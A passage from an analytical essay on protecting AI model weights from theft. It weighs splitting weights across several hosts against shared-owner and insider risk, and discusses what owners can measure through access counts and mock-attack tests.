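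A more cautious assumption than independence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose PC-MoE system divides a model's experts among several parties, assume that each extra colluder multiplies the likelihood of a conspiracy by a fixed factor, γ. With γ at 0.5, two colluders are half as likely as one, and three are a quarter as likely. This is much more pessimistic than assuming the hosts are independent, which, with h at 5%, would make thefts from both hosts about 38 times less likely than a theft from exactly one.

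The chance that every host is compromised still shrinks with each added host, but not if one company sets them all up. Suppose there are eight hosts, a 5% chance that exactly one is compromised, and a γ of 0.5, so that each additional compromised host halves the probability. The chance that all eight are compromised is then 5% divided by 128, or about 0.04%. If one company sets up all eight and a thief has a 2% chance of stealing its credentials, the chance is at least 2%, about 50 times higher. The credentials give the thief all eight shares without recruiting anyone, so adding a ninth host wouldn't help.

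Zhang and colleagues treat γ as an adjustable setting and don't estimate it from data, so their risk figures are only as accurate as a guess about how people collude. They calculate that their design reduces the risk of leaking training data fourfold when γ is 0.5, but that a tenfold reduction needs a γ of about 0.28 or less.

### What an owner can measure

An owner can count the people and programs that can read its plaintext weights, change its key policies or log in at both hosts. After planning a split, it can count again to see how many the split would add. It can also measure how long a staged theft goes unnoticed.

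The owner can learn still more by hiring people to attack it. Bunn describes how US nuclear plants test their guards against mock attackers, with both sides using equipment similar to laser tag. The tests aren't fully realistic, because the guards know when one is happening, but they have exposed many weaknesses. Each test uses an attacking force of a defined size and skill, because guards who can stop three attackers may be unable to stop ten. A model owner could similarly test itself against an outside hacker, an engineer with ordinary access and an administrator.

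Such tests measure how often an attempt succeeds, but not how often anyone tries. Suppose test attackers get the weights through the owner in three attempts out of ten. Then q is about 2% if a real thief tries once every 15 years, and about 10% if one tries every three years. So the same test result is consistent with both the careful owner and the leaky one.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed, but neither source estimates how often insiders try to steal weights. RAND scores attack methods from 1 to 5, but the scores are rough averages of expert opinion about whether a single operation would succeed against a company with basic security.

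The overlap between hosts is even harder to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a single component fails, but very little about joint failures. Owners of split models have less of both kinds of information, and they can't tell how many connections between hosts remain after they remove the ones they find.

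Developers' published safety policies don't fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for quantitative security thresholds. The developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" without saying how unlikely theft should be.

An owner doesn't need to know q precisely to decide whether splitting would reduce its risk. Splitting reduces the risk if q rises by less than about twice the part of h that the hosts don't share. If each host has a 5% risk and half of that comes from shared flaws, the limit for the careful owner is a rise of about 4.9 percentage points. If each host has a 1% risk and half is shared, the limit for the leaky owner is only about 0.9 points, and a handful of extra administrators could raise q by that much.
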